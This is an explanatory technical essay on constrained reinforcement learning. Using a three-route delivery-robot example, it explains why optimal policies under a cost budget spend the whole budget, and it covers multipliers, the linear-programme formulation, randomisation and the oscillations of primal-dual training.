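# Why optimal constrained policies spend the entire cost budget

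## Constrained policies, cost budgets and multipliers

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much numerical reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, a cost, for things the designer wants to keep rare, such as a robot arm hitting a person or a vehicle exceeding a safe speed. The agent still maximises reward, but it must keep its average cost within a limit the designer fixes in advance. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) proposed this as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents, and released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, to test it.

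When incurring more cost would increase reward, anyone predicting or auditing the agent's behaviour can expect an optimal policy to use the entire cost budget. This leaves no margin, so if the measured cost is too low, the true cost will exceed the limit.

### The constrained problem

The usual model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The expected return of a policy, J_R(π), is the total reward per episode, averaged over the episodes the policy could produce.

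A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the same thing with one or more cost functions added, and a limit for each. Much of the theory comes from a 1999 monograph by Eitan Altman; Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give a compact version for deep learning. With a single cost the problem is:

maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

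Here J_C(π) is the expected cost, defined like J_R but with costs in place of rewards, and d is the cost budget. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is at most d. With several costs, a feasible policy must satisfy every limit.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses episodes of at most 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25, which are typical values. In its locomotion tasks, a step costs 1 if the simulated robot is moving faster than a set threshold and 0 otherwise. A feasible policy may therefore exceed the threshold on up to 25 steps per episode, on average.

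### A delivery robot with three routes

A much smaller problem shows how budgets work. A delivery robot chooses one route per episode. Faster routes earn more reward but bring it closer to pedestrians, which counts as cost. The cost budget is 25.

| Route | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 9 | 20 |
| Fast | 10 | 40 |

Slow and Middle are each feasible, but taking Fast every time is not. The robot can also follow a randomised policy, which chooses among the routes with fixed probabilities. Its expected reward and cost are the weighted averages of those of the routes. If the robot tosses a fair coin between Slow and Fast, it earns 8 on average at an average cost of 20. That is feasible, but Middle is better because it earns 9 for the same cost. We still need to find which mixture of the three routes is best within the budget, and what it costs.

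An optimal policy in a CMDP may need to randomise. Without constraints, some deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is always optimal. With a constraint, this can fail, as a two-state example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, which leaves both its reward and a second score unchanged, or move right, which adds 1 to its reward and subtracts 1 from the second score. An agent that starts on the right gains 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the second score must average at least zero.

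Suppose three episodes in four start on the left. Always moving right violates the constraint, because the second score averages −0.5. Always staying is the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint, and it earns 0.25. An agent that randomly moves right a third of the time also satisfies it and earns 0.5. According to the post, randomization is hard to defend to customers or regulators, but a designer who rules it out for that reason may get less reward.

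### The limit applies to an average

The constraint J_C(π) ≤ d limits only the average cost, so a single episode can cost more than d. The robot may take Fast on some days, at a cost of 40, if lower-cost days bring the average down enough. Tetteh and Fleming give a more extreme example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

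Averaging also lets a policy move cost from one situation to another. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, describe a person who may win a lottery and wants to end up broke no more than 30 per cent of the time. Losing is overwhelmingly likely, and a loser who lives sensibly stays some way under the limit, which leaves the unused part for the winner. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal plan is for the winner to squander everything, because such a rare event barely changes the average. Chong and colleagues treat this as a defect in the form of the constraint, which seems right. The obvious repair is to require the limit to hold on every run, but that can leave no feasible policy. This happens in an older example by Haviv, which they also discuss, where chance alone sends half of all runs into a region where the cost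 is over the limit.

The same thing can happen across budgets. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) train language-model agents whose allowance of tokens, tool calls or steps varies by episode. They point out that if one constraint pools all these episodes, a policy can overspend on tight allowances and make up for it on generous ones. Their constrained methods therefore set a separate limit for each allowance size on how often the agent overspends.

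For an auditor, "within budget" therefore applies only to a particular set of episodes, since the same policy can exceed the budget on a different mix of tasks.

### Pricing the cost

The older and simpler way to discourage a cost is to subtract it from the reward at a fixed rate. Constrained methods often use a close relative of this, the penalised objective:

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier, λ, is a nonnegative number that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes as a learned price. Unlike an ordinary penalty, λ is adjusted during training, rising when the measured cost exceeds the budget and falling when the cost is below it.

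If λ is fixed, the budget d does not affect which policy scores highest, because the term λd is the same for every policy. When λ is 0.04, the robot's best-scoring route is Fast, at a cost of 40. When λ is 0.06, it is Middle, at a cost of 20, and when λ is 0.2, it is Slow, at a cost of zero. At one value of λ between 0.04 and 0.06, Middle, Fast and every mixture of the two tie, including mixtures that exceed the budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes this point in general: even a designer who knew the right multiplier could not recover the right policy just by maximising the penalised objective, because other policies may share the top score.

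Ray and colleagues object to a fixed penalty for two reasons. First, a designer who knows the required level of safety cannot convert it into a penalty before training. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may yield an agent that learns nothing. Second, even a fixed penalty that eventually leads to safe behaviour does nothing to secure safety during training. They hold that constraints resolve both problems. This seems overstated for the second problem, at least for methods that adjust a multiplier, because the agent can exceed the limit while the multiplier is still adapting, as Bista warns.

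The first objection has some experimental support from outside reinforcement learning. In *Position*, which argues for constraints in deep learning generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for updating an adaptive multiplier, 15 did. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a working coefficient, so the result is about how much searching a fixed penalty takes. In another example, where a network had to lose half its parameters, the search took seven full training runs.

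Their argument about accountability matters more to someone reading another team's results. Anyone can check a budget of 25 against measured cost, but a penalty coefficient of 0.06 can't be checked that way, and a team that lowers it relaxes the requirement in a way that can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues do allow that a penalty is better for a soft preference with no clear threshold. If every pedestrian encounter is a bit worse than none, and no particular number of them is acceptable, a budget adds a threshold that the problem doesn't have.

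### Nothing to gain below the budget

The constrained problem ranks feasible policies by reward alone. Under a cost budget of 25, two policies that both earn a reward of 9 are equally good solutions, even if one has a cost of 24 and the other has a cost of 0.

The penalised objective leads to the same ranking once λ is free to vary. Take any policy and let λ settle wherever it makes the score lowest. If the policy costs more than d, a larger λ always lowers the score further, without end, so no infeasible policy can win. If it costs less than d, the bracket is negative and any positive λ would add to the score, so the lowest value comes at λ = 0, where only J_R remains. Unused budget therefore earns nothing. (At an optimum the multiplier and the unused budget cannot both be positive, a condition known as complementary slackness.)

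Optimal constrained policies spend the entire cost budget by design. Ray and colleagues chose constraints over methods that trade several objectives against each other because, in their view, safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further brings no useful extra safety. The threshold d is meant to be set at that point, so an agent that gave up reward to go below d would be wasting that reward.

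This is a reasonable defence of thresholds in general, but a weaker defence of any particular number. Once a structure can carry its load with the required safety factor, there is little point in doubling the steel. In Safety Gym, however, the designer chooses d, and the standard cost is a count of unsafe steps. It is not obvious that a robot that touches hazards on 25 steps is as safe as one that touches them on five. If the real saturation point is lower than d, the optimiser will still not penalise any cost up to d. Ray and colleagues' rules for ranking training runs do favour lower costs within the limit. If two agents satisfy the constraint and have the same return, the one with the lower cost over the whole of training ranks higher. But this ranking is applied after training, and the objective the agent trains on has no such tie-break.

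An agent with a cost budget is like a shopper with a fixed sum of money who always wants more of what the shop sells. Leftover money is of no use to the shopper, so the shopper spends all of it. However, the shopper knows the prices, while the agent has to estimate them.

### Where the agent's idea of cost comes from

The agent has to estimate J_C(π) from experience, either by averaging the costs of recent episodes or by using a cost critic. A cost critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the future cost of a state or of an action in that state. For the delivery robot, an accurate critic would predict 0, 20 and 40 for the three routes. In longer tasks, the agent can use the critic at each step to identify which actions are likely to lead to high costs later.

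A critic's output and a reported cost are often different quantities, even when both are accurate. Achiam and colleagues define expected cost with a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so a cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t. Safety Gym's evaluation adds up costs without discounting. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they test train their critics on discounted costs, while the evaluation uses undiscounted totals. With γ = 0.99, a unit of cost at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted sum but 1 to the undiscounted total, so a critic's prediction cannot be compared directly with a budget of 25 unsafe steps.

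## Predicting whether the budget will be spent

An optimal policy spends its whole budget if the agent would overspend when cost did not matter. An unconstrained optimum is a policy that earns the most reward possible when cost is ignored. If every unconstrained optimum costs more than the budget d, every optimal policy under the constraint costs exactly d. The delivery robot's only unconstrained optimum is to take Fast every time, which costs 40, so its best policy under a budget of 25 must cost 25.

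One proof mixes two policies and takes a few lines. A longer proof uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that an optimum of a well-behaved constrained problem satisfies. The longer proof also shows how much more reward a slightly larger budget would allow.

### Mixing in the unconstrained optimum

A robot that always takes Middle earns 9 at a cost of 20, which leaves 5 of the budget unused. If it instead chooses at random before each episode, taking Fast with probability 1/4 and Middle otherwise, its average cost rises to 25 and its average reward to 9.25. Always taking Middle is therefore not the best policy within the budget.

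The same move improves on any feasible policy with slack, meaning an unused part of the budget, d − J_C(π). Let π be such a policy and let π* be an unconstrained optimum. Every unconstrained optimum costs more than d, so π is not one of them and earns less than π*. Before each episode, the agent picks π* with probability q and π otherwise, and follows its choice to the end. The averages are:

reward = J_R(π) + q[J_R(π*) − J_R(π)]

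cost = J_C(π) + q[J_C(π*) − J_C(π)]

For any q above zero, the mixture's reward is higher than π's. Its cost stays within the budget as long as q is at most (d − J_C(π)) / (J_C(π*) − J_C(π)), which is positive because π has slack. So some mixture has a higher reward than π and stays within the budget, which means π cannot be optimal.

The argument also puts a number on the loss. At the largest permitted q, the gain is the slack times the extra reward of π* per unit of its extra cost. A robot that always takes Slow has a slack of 25, and Fast offers 4 more reward for 40 more cost, so the robot is giving up at least 25 × 4/40 = 2.5. (The true loss is 3.25, because mixing Middle and Fast does better than mixing Slow and Fast.)

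The proof holds for any number of states, and even when reward and cost have different discount factors, because it uses only the fact that a mixture's average reward and cost are weighted averages of those of the policies being mixed. It also holds when no policy is strictly under the limit, because every feasible policy then has a cost of exactly d. However, it requires an agent that can randomise, which some agents cannot do.

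The agent must also choose randomly between the policies once per episode, not at every step. Suppose a robot that always turns left takes a shortcut made of two left turns, and one that always turns right stays on the main road. Choosing between these two policies once per trip gives each route half the time. Tossing a fair coin at every turn gives the shortcut only a quarter of the time, and half the trips end up on neither route. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved an early version of the result for systems that run indefinitely. They warn in a footnote that averaging the two policies' long-run behaviour is tempting but wrong when the coin is tossed at each step. Their proof does use a coin at each step, but it relies on continuity instead of averaging. As the coin's bias shifts from always choosing a policy that costs less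 than the limit to always choosing one that costs more, the cost changes without jumps, so at some bias it equals the limit.

### The constrained problem as a linear programme

The KKT conditions are easiest to state after a change of variables. Instead of the probability of each action in each state, take the number of times the agent uses that action there:

x(s,a) = the sum over steps t of γ^t × Pr(the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a)

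The policy's occupancy measure, x(s,a), is the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. J_R is the sum of r(s,a)x(s,a) over all pairs, and J_C is the sum of c(s,a)x(s,a), where r(s,a) and c(s,a) are the reward and cost of one step. Both sums are linear in x, but neither is generally linear in the action probabilities.

The visit counts must be consistent with one another, since an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s and P for the transition probabilities, the constrained problem becomes:

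maximise Σ r(s,a)x(s,a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′,a′)x(s′,a′) for every state s

Σ c(s,a)x(s,a) ≤ d

x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every pair

This is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and fast, reliable solvers exist for it. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999, reissued in 2021) formulates the discounted problem this way. The robot has only one state and makes one choice per episode, so x is the share of episodes in which it takes each route, and the consistency condition requires only that the three shares add up to 1.

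Any table of counts that meets these conditions comes from a policy, and *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to recover it. In each state, the agent takes action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total count for that state. The recovered policy needs no memory and has the same expected reward and cost as whatever produced the counts, even if that was a mixture that picks a policy at random once per episode.

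The recovered probabilities usually differ from the odds of the lottery. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a cautious policy reaches a certain crossing ten times per episode and always stops, while a hasty one reaches it twice and never stops. An even mixture of the two averages five stops and one failure to stop per episode, so the equivalent memoryless policy stops with probability 5/6, not 1/2.

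The programme requires reward and cost to have the same discount factor, because it uses one table of counts for both. It also handles tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting (γ = 1), if the state includes the step number. The post reports a result by Eugene Feinberg that when many constraints each have their own discount factor, even determining whether a feasible policy exists can be intractable.

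### Four conditions for an optimum

In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a policy π is optimal exactly when some number λ satisfies all of these:

- Feasibility: J_C(π) ≤ d.
- Stationarity: no policy, feasible or not, has a higher value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) than π.
- Non-negative multiplier: λ ≥ 0.
- Complementary slackness: λ(d − J_C(π)) = 0.

Feasibility is just the original limit. Stationarity means that π would be a best policy in an ordinary problem without constraints, where each step pays r(s,a) − λc(s,a). This can be checked one state at a time. If v(s) is the best penalised return obtainable from state s onwards, then for every action a,

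r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s,a)v(s′) ≤ v(s)

with equality for the actions that π takes in the states it visits. A non-negative multiplier means that cost can carry a charge but never a bonus. Complementary slackness rules out charging for budget when some is left over. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, derive the same property from the linear programme: at the optimum, only constraints that hold with equality alter the reward.

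It takes one line to see that the conditions are sufficient. For any feasible policy π′,

J_R(π′) ≤ J_R(π′) + λ(d − J_C(π′)) ≤ J_R(π) + λ(d − J_C(π)) = J_R(π)

The first step holds because λ and the slack of π′ are both non-negative, the second by stationarity, and the last by complementary slackness. Therefore, no feasible policy earns more than π. Chong and colleagues give essentially this proof for long-run averages. Conversely, every optimum has such a λ, by the theory of linear programmes.

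The multiplier λ gives another proof of the main result. When every unconstrained optimum costs more than d, λ cannot be 0, because stationarity would then make π an unconstrained optimum, and π would exceed the budget. So λ is positive, and by complementary slackness π costs exactly d.

A positive multiplier implies that the constraint binds, meaning it holds with equality, but a constraint can also bind when the multiplier is zero. With a budget of exactly 40, the robot can use the entire budget by taking Fast every time. λ = 0 still satisfies all four conditions, because the robot would choose Fast even without a limit. An auditor who finds a cost equal to the budget therefore can't conclude that the limit changes the agent's behavior.

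Chong and colleagues also show that the stationarity condition holds with the same multiplier λ at every state the agent can reach from the start. The optimal policy therefore incurs cost wherever a unit of cost adds more than λ of reward, and avoids it wherever it adds less. This condition doesn't keep the average cost of each kind of episode near d. In Haviv's example, the limit on the frequency of bad states is 0.125, but half of all runs get stuck at 0.2 by chance. Chong and colleagues calculate that this leaves a limit of 0.05 for the runs in which the agent still has a choice. If cost were measured only on those runs, the policy would appear to be far below its stated budget, even though it had no slack.

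### When some policy is strictly under the limit

Textbook treatments usually add Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to cost strictly less than d. For finite problems, a multiplier exists without it. Slater's condition puts a ceiling on how large the multiplier can be. If a policy π₀ has slack, stationarity implies that its penalised objective is no higher than the optimal reward, and rearranging gives:

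λ ≤ (optimal reward − J_R(π₀)) / (d − J_C(π₀))

For the robot under a budget of 25, Slow gives a ceiling on λ of (9.25 − 6)/25 = 0.13. Under a budget of 0, no policy has slack, and every λ of 0.15 or more satisfies the conditions, so an algorithm that searches for λ could keep raising it without ever violating them.

Slater's condition matters more with a continuous range of actions, because without it there may be no multiplier. For example, suppose an agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1 and earns √a at a cost of a, with a budget of 0. Only a = 0 is feasible, but the square root rises so steeply near zero that, for any finite λ, some positive speed has a higher penalised objective than a = 0. Beutler and Ross note that such cases exist when no policy is under the limit, and that the multiplier method cannot handle them. The optimal policy still spends the whole budget in these cases,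 because every feasible policy costs exactly d.

### How much reward another unit of budget buys

The trade-off curve R*(d) gives the highest reward attainable at each budget d. For the robot, it rises from 6 at a budget of 0 to 9 at a budget of 20, then to 10 at a budget of 40, and stays at 10 for larger budgets. Its slope is 0.15 up to a budget of 20, 0.05 between 20 and 40, and 0 after that.

The curve is always concave, so each additional unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before. Mixing policies also proves this. Following the best policy for each of two budgets half the time gives a cost of at most the average of the two budgets and a reward equal to the average of the two rewards, so the curve at the midpoint is at least that high. The same holds for any other weights. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues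 (2019) carry out this proof by averaging occupancy measures, which extends it to continuous states and actions. They combine the result with Slater's condition to show that the penalised problem, with the right multiplier, has the same optimal value as the constrained one.

Their theorem covers arbitrary policies, but real agents usually choose actions with a neural network, which can represent only some policies exactly. They also prove that if the network can approximate every policy closely enough, the loss in optimal value is at most proportional to the approximation error. The constant of proportionality grows as γ approaches 1, so the guarantee is weaker for long tasks.

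The multiplier is the slope of the trade-off curve. To see why, let π′ be the best policy for some other budget d′. Its reward is at most J_R(π′) + λ(d′ − J_C(π′)), which is its penalised objective at budget d plus λ(d′ − d). By stationarity, that objective is at most R*(d), so:

R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ(d′ − d)

The line of slope λ through the point on the curve at d therefore lies on or above the whole curve. If the curve is smooth at d, this is the only line through that point that does so, but if the curve has a corner there, lines with a range of slopes do.

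The solutions for four budgets show each of these cases:

| Budget | Best policy | Reward | Cost | Slack | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | All Middle | 9 | 20 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 25 | 75% Middle, 25% Fast | 9.25 | 25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 40 | All Fast | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 to 0.05 |
| 45 | All Fast | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0 |

At a budget of 20, Middle must have the highest reward after the charge for cost. It matches or beats Slow when 9 − 20λ ≥ 6, so λ can be at most 0.15. It matches or beats Fast when 9 − 20λ ≥ 10 − 40λ, so λ must be at least 0.05. Two solvers can therefore find the same policy but return correct multipliers that differ by a factor of three. The upper value is the reward lost per unit if the budget shrinks, and the lower value is the reward gained per unit if it grows.

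With a budget of 25, the best policy uses both Middle and Fast, so the two must have equal value after the charge. They do only at λ = 0.05, where each is worth 8 and Slow is worth 6. Spending the full budget then requires shares of 0.75 for Middle and 0.25 for Fast, since 20 × 0.75 + 40 × 0.25 = 25.

At the corner, where the budget is 40, the constraint binds but the multiplier is zero. Each unit cut from the budget would reduce the robot's reward by 0.05, but a larger budget would not increase it. A budget is unlikely to land exactly on such a corner by accident, but a team that sets d to the measured cost of its existing unconstrained agent will end up very close to one. At a budget of 45, the robot cannot use the last 5 units to earn more reward, so it leaves them unused and λ must be 0.

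The multiplier predicts the loss reliably only for small changes in the budget. If the team cuts the robot's budget from 25 to 15, the multiplier at 25 predicts a loss of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. But the best policy at 15 mixes Slow and Middle and earns 8.25, so the actual loss is 1. Because the curve is concave, the multiplier at the old budget gives a lower bound on the loss from a cut, and the multiplier at the new budget gives an upper bound, here 1.5. Paternain and colleagues use the upper bound in their proof about neural networks.

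### Why the best policy usually randomises

A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, so their costs take finitely many values. The robot's deterministic policies cost 0, 20 or 40. A budget of 25 falls between two of these costs, so only a mixture of policies can cost exactly 25. The optimal policy is deterministic only if the budget d equals the cost of a suitable deterministic policy, or if the unconstrained optimum costs no more than d.

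Beutler and Ross show how to find the two policies to mix. For each λ, they take a deterministic policy with the best penalised objective. Its cost never rises as λ rises. (If π_a is best at λ_a and π_b is best at a smaller λ_b, adding their optimality inequalities gives (λ_a − λ_b)(J_C(π_a) − J_C(π_b)) ≤ 0.) So at some λ the cost either equals d or jumps across it. If it jumps, the policies on the two sides of the jump are the ones to mix. For the robot, the jump is at λ = 0.05, with Fast just below and Middle just above. Middle costs 5 less than the budget and 20 less than Fast, so Fast gets 5/20 of the episodes.

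A search over λ can go wrong if it ignores the jump. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (Xiao, Lv and colleagues, 2019) allocates coupons to users of the payment service Alipay. It uses the same fact about falling costs to find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, and the search stops early once the cost is within the budget and close enough to it. With the robot's three routes and a budget of 25, the candidates would cost 20 or 40 however finely the search divided the interval. Such jumps are probably harmless in the coupon setting. With so many users, a small change in λ alters the decision for only a few of them, so the jumps should be small compared with the total budget.

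The number of constraints limits how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. If a linear programme has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where there are at most as many positive variables as constraints, not counting the non-negativity constraints. The programme for a constrained MDP has one consistency condition per state and one constraint for each of its K costs. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, because the agent must act there. The whole policy therefore needs at most K actions beyond one per visited state. The robot has one state and one cost, so it never needs more than two routes.

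For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves the corresponding result that an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states when there are K constraints. For a single constraint, Beutler and Ross had already shown that randomising between two actions in one state is enough. Even in a large task, an optimal policy can therefore be deterministic in every state but one and still need the random choice there to reach the cost limit.

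An agent that randomises in only one state may still randomise many times, because it does so on every visit. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) points out that a memoryless policy may have to randomise infinitely often. It constructs optimal policies that avoid this, in which the amount of randomising in any single run depends on the number of constraints.

The choice between these versions doesn't affect the expected cost, but it can greatly change the spread. Suppose an episode contains 100 risky moments, and the best policy acts unsafely in a quarter of them on average. An agent that randomizes once per episode will have a cost of either 0 or 100 in each episode. An agent that randomizes independently at each moment will nearly always have a cost between 16 and 34. Both agents are optimal and average 25, but an average measured over a few episodes will be much noisier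 for the first agent.

### Comparing the unconstrained optimum with the budget

To predict whether a constrained agent will use its entire budget d, you can train the same agent with cost ignored and measure its average cost, using the same mix of tasks and the same discounting as the budget. If that average is clearly above d, the best constrained policy should cost d. If it is below d, the unconstrained agent already solves the constrained problem, so the correct multiplier is 0 and the constraint doesn't affect the reward.

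The test needs the policy with the highest reward, which is not always the one with the highest cost. Xiao and colleagues get this slightly wrong. They infer a positive multiplier from the assumptions that always choosing the lowest-cost action stays under the budget and always choosing the highest-cost action exceeds it. Suppose the robot has a fourth route through a crowded market, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 80, and the budget is 45. Both assumptions hold, but the best policy is still to take Fast every time, with a slack of 5 and a multiplier of 0. For coupons, the mistake may rarely matter, since larger coupons presumably attract more users. In robotics, many high-cost behaviours earn no reward. Driving in circles through a hazard has a high cost and a low reward, so its cost can't be used to predict whether the limit will bind.

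The prediction can also be wrong when policies tie for the highest reward. Suppose a riverside route earns 10, like Fast, but costs only 15. Training on reward alone doesn't favor either route, so the agent might settle on Fast, at a cost of 40. That cost would suggest that a budget of 25 will bind, although always taking the riverside route earns the maximum reward and leaves 10 of the budget unspent. Adding a very small penalty on cost during training avoids this error. In a finite problem, a small enough penalty selects the lowest-cost policy among those with the highest reward, and that policy's cost is the one to compare with d.

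A more common problem is that the trained agent falls short of the true optimum. If the agent trained without a limit never discovers Fast and settles on Middle, its cost is 20. The test then predicts a slack of 5 under a budget of 25, but the true optimum has no slack. A measured cost below d is therefore weaker evidence than one above it, particularly if reward was still rising when training stopped.

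Part of the test does not require finding the optimum, because the mixing argument works with any policy that earns more reward than the one being tested. If a constrained agent has slack and another available policy earns more reward, the constrained agent is not optimal. When the other policy costs more than d, the formula for the gain gives a lower bound on how much more reward the constrained agent could earn. An auditor can run this check without further training by using the saved versions of an agent from a single training run.

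With several cost limits, the comparison shows only that at least one limit will bind. If no unconstrained optimum satisfies all the limits, then for any unconstrained optimum, at least one of the limits it breaks must bind at the constrained optimum. Otherwise the agent could mix in a little of the unconstrained optimum and gain reward without breaking any limit. The other limits may have slack. Suppose Fast also uses 100 units of battery, the other routes use none, and average battery use may not exceed 10. Fast breaks both limits, since its pedestrian cost of 40 is over the budget of 25. The battery limit allows Fast in only one episode in ten, and the best policy takes Middle in the rest. That policy earns 9.1 and uses the full battery allowance, but its pedestrian cost is only 22.

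## How training moves the cost to the limit

The robot's best policy under a budget of 25 can be calculated from a table of three rewards and three costs. A learning agent has no such table, so it has to find both the policy and the multiplier by trial and error. The usual method, primal-dual training, alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and correcting the multiplier.

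### The multiplier update

Each round of primal-dual training has four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. The training program averages the total costs of those episodes. The average, Ĵ_C, is an estimate of the policy's expected cost.
3. The program updates the multiplier: λ ← [λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)]₊
4. The program adjusts the policy to increase J_R − λJ_C.

Here η is a small step size, and [ ]₊ replaces a negative number with zero. Some versions update the policy before the multiplier. In deep learning, step 4 usually uses a cost critic, while step 3 uses the measured average.

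The multiplier λ can stop changing only if it is zero and the estimated cost is at or below d, or if it is positive and the estimated cost equals d. This is complementary slackness again, with estimated cost in place of true cost. Suppose a policy costs 15 under a budget of 25 while λ is positive. Every round then lowers λ by 10η, which reduces the penalty on cost, until the policy's cost starts to rise or λ reaches zero. The limit therefore acts as a set point as well as a ceiling, like the temperature on a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also calls the limit a set point.

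Training does not even have to settle for the average cost to approach d. If λ never touches zero, adding up K rounds of updates gives:

average estimated cost over the run = d + (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

As long as λ stays bounded, the last term shrinks as the run gets longer. If λ reaches zero, the average can only be lower than this.

The same sum shows why agents break the limit early in training. A multiplier that starts at zero rises only when the agent goes over budget, and reaching a value λ takes a total excess of at least λ/η. With η = 0.0001, the robot has to take Fast for 34 rounds, going 15 over budget each time, before λ passes 0.05. A larger step size or a higher starting multiplier shortens this phase.

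### A robot that alternates between two routes

The simplest version to analyse is what Paternain and colleagues call dual descent. The program finds the best policy for the current λ before each multiplier update. With the budget included, the penalised objective is 10 − 15λ for Fast and 9 + 5λ for Middle. Plotting the larger of the two against λ gives a curve with its minimum at λ = 0.05, where both equal 9.25, the best reward the robot can earn within its budget. The update moves λ towards 0.05 because the slope of the curve is d minus the cost of the best policy.

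Suppose η is 0.0001, the cost estimates are exact, and λ has reached 0.0498:

| Round | λ before | Best route | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0498 | Fast | 40 | 0.0513 |
| 2 | 0.0513 | Middle | 20 | 0.0508 |
| 3 | 0.0508 | Middle | 20 | 0.0503 |
| 4 | 0.0503 | Middle | 20 | 0.0498 |

The fifth round repeats the first. The robot takes Fast when λ is just below 0.05, which raises λ by 15η, and Middle when λ is just above 0.05, which lowers it by 5η. Three rounds on Middle therefore cancel one on Fast, so the robot takes Fast a quarter of the time. The run's average cost of 25 and average reward of 9.25 match those of the optimal policy, although no single policy in the run has a cost of 25.

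A smaller step size doesn't help, and neither would a finer search over λ, because the cost still jumps between 40 and 20. Paternain and colleagues prove that dual descent brings the penalised objective close to its optimal value, with an error that depends on the step size and on how well the program optimises the policy at each λ. That guarantee concerns the multiplier, so it holds for this robot even though the robot's policy never settles.

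### The average policy and the last one

Researchers call the policy after each round an iterate. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that guarantees for primal-dual methods typically apply to the average of the iterates, a policy that picks one iterate at random and follows it. Deploying that policy requires storing every iterate. It would meet the limit only on average over the random choice, and any single iterate could exceed the limit by a lot.

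Teams usually keep the final policy from training. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) proves its result for an average over all rounds, but its practical algorithm returns the final policy because storing the others would take too much memory. The robot's final policy costs either 20 or 40, depending on when training stops. Choosing a saved policy by its reward is worse, because it always selects Fast. An auditor should therefore measure the cost of the policy the team plans to deploy, and not rely on an average over the last part of training.

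Entropy regularisation, which gives the agent a small bonus for randomness, can make the last iterate converge. The best policy then shifts gradually as λ changes, instead of jumping from one route to another. If the robot's bonus is 0.1 times the entropy of its choice of route, λ settles at about 0.0555. The robot then takes Fast a quarter of the time and Middle almost all of the rest, so a single policy has a cost of 25. If the step size is above about 0.0027, however, λ overshoots and the swings return.

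Lu and colleagues add a similar bonus, plus a term that pulls the multiplier towards zero. They prove that the last iterate comes within ε of optimal after a number of policy updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Unlike many earlier proofs, theirs does not require training episodes to have some chance of starting in every possible state. Their result covers only tables of action probabilities and a simple family of parametrised policies, so it does not guarantee that a deep agent will settle.

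### Why the cost and the multiplier swing

A deep agent's policy changes by small steps, so it does not jump between routes as the robot's does. It can still oscillate. Let x be the share of episodes in which the robot takes Fast, with Middle for the rest. Its cost is 20 + 20x, and its penalised objective increases with x at a rate of 1 − 20λ. If the policy climbs this slope while λ follows the standard update, then:

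rate of change of x = 1 − 20λ

rate of change of λ = η(20x − 5)

Both rates are zero at x = 1/4 and λ = 0.05, the optimum. Starting anywhere else, the two equations combine to give:

acceleration of x = −400η(x − 1/4)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so x swings around 1/4 forever as long as it stays between 0 and 1. In most real problems, the rewards and costs are curved functions of the policy's parameters. This curvature damps the swings somewhat, but often not enough to prevent large ones.

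Stooke and colleagues explain the swings using control engineering. The standard update makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. The penalty is then strongest when there is no violation left to correct, so the cost keeps falling. As a result, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. They recorded this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot with a cost limit of 200.

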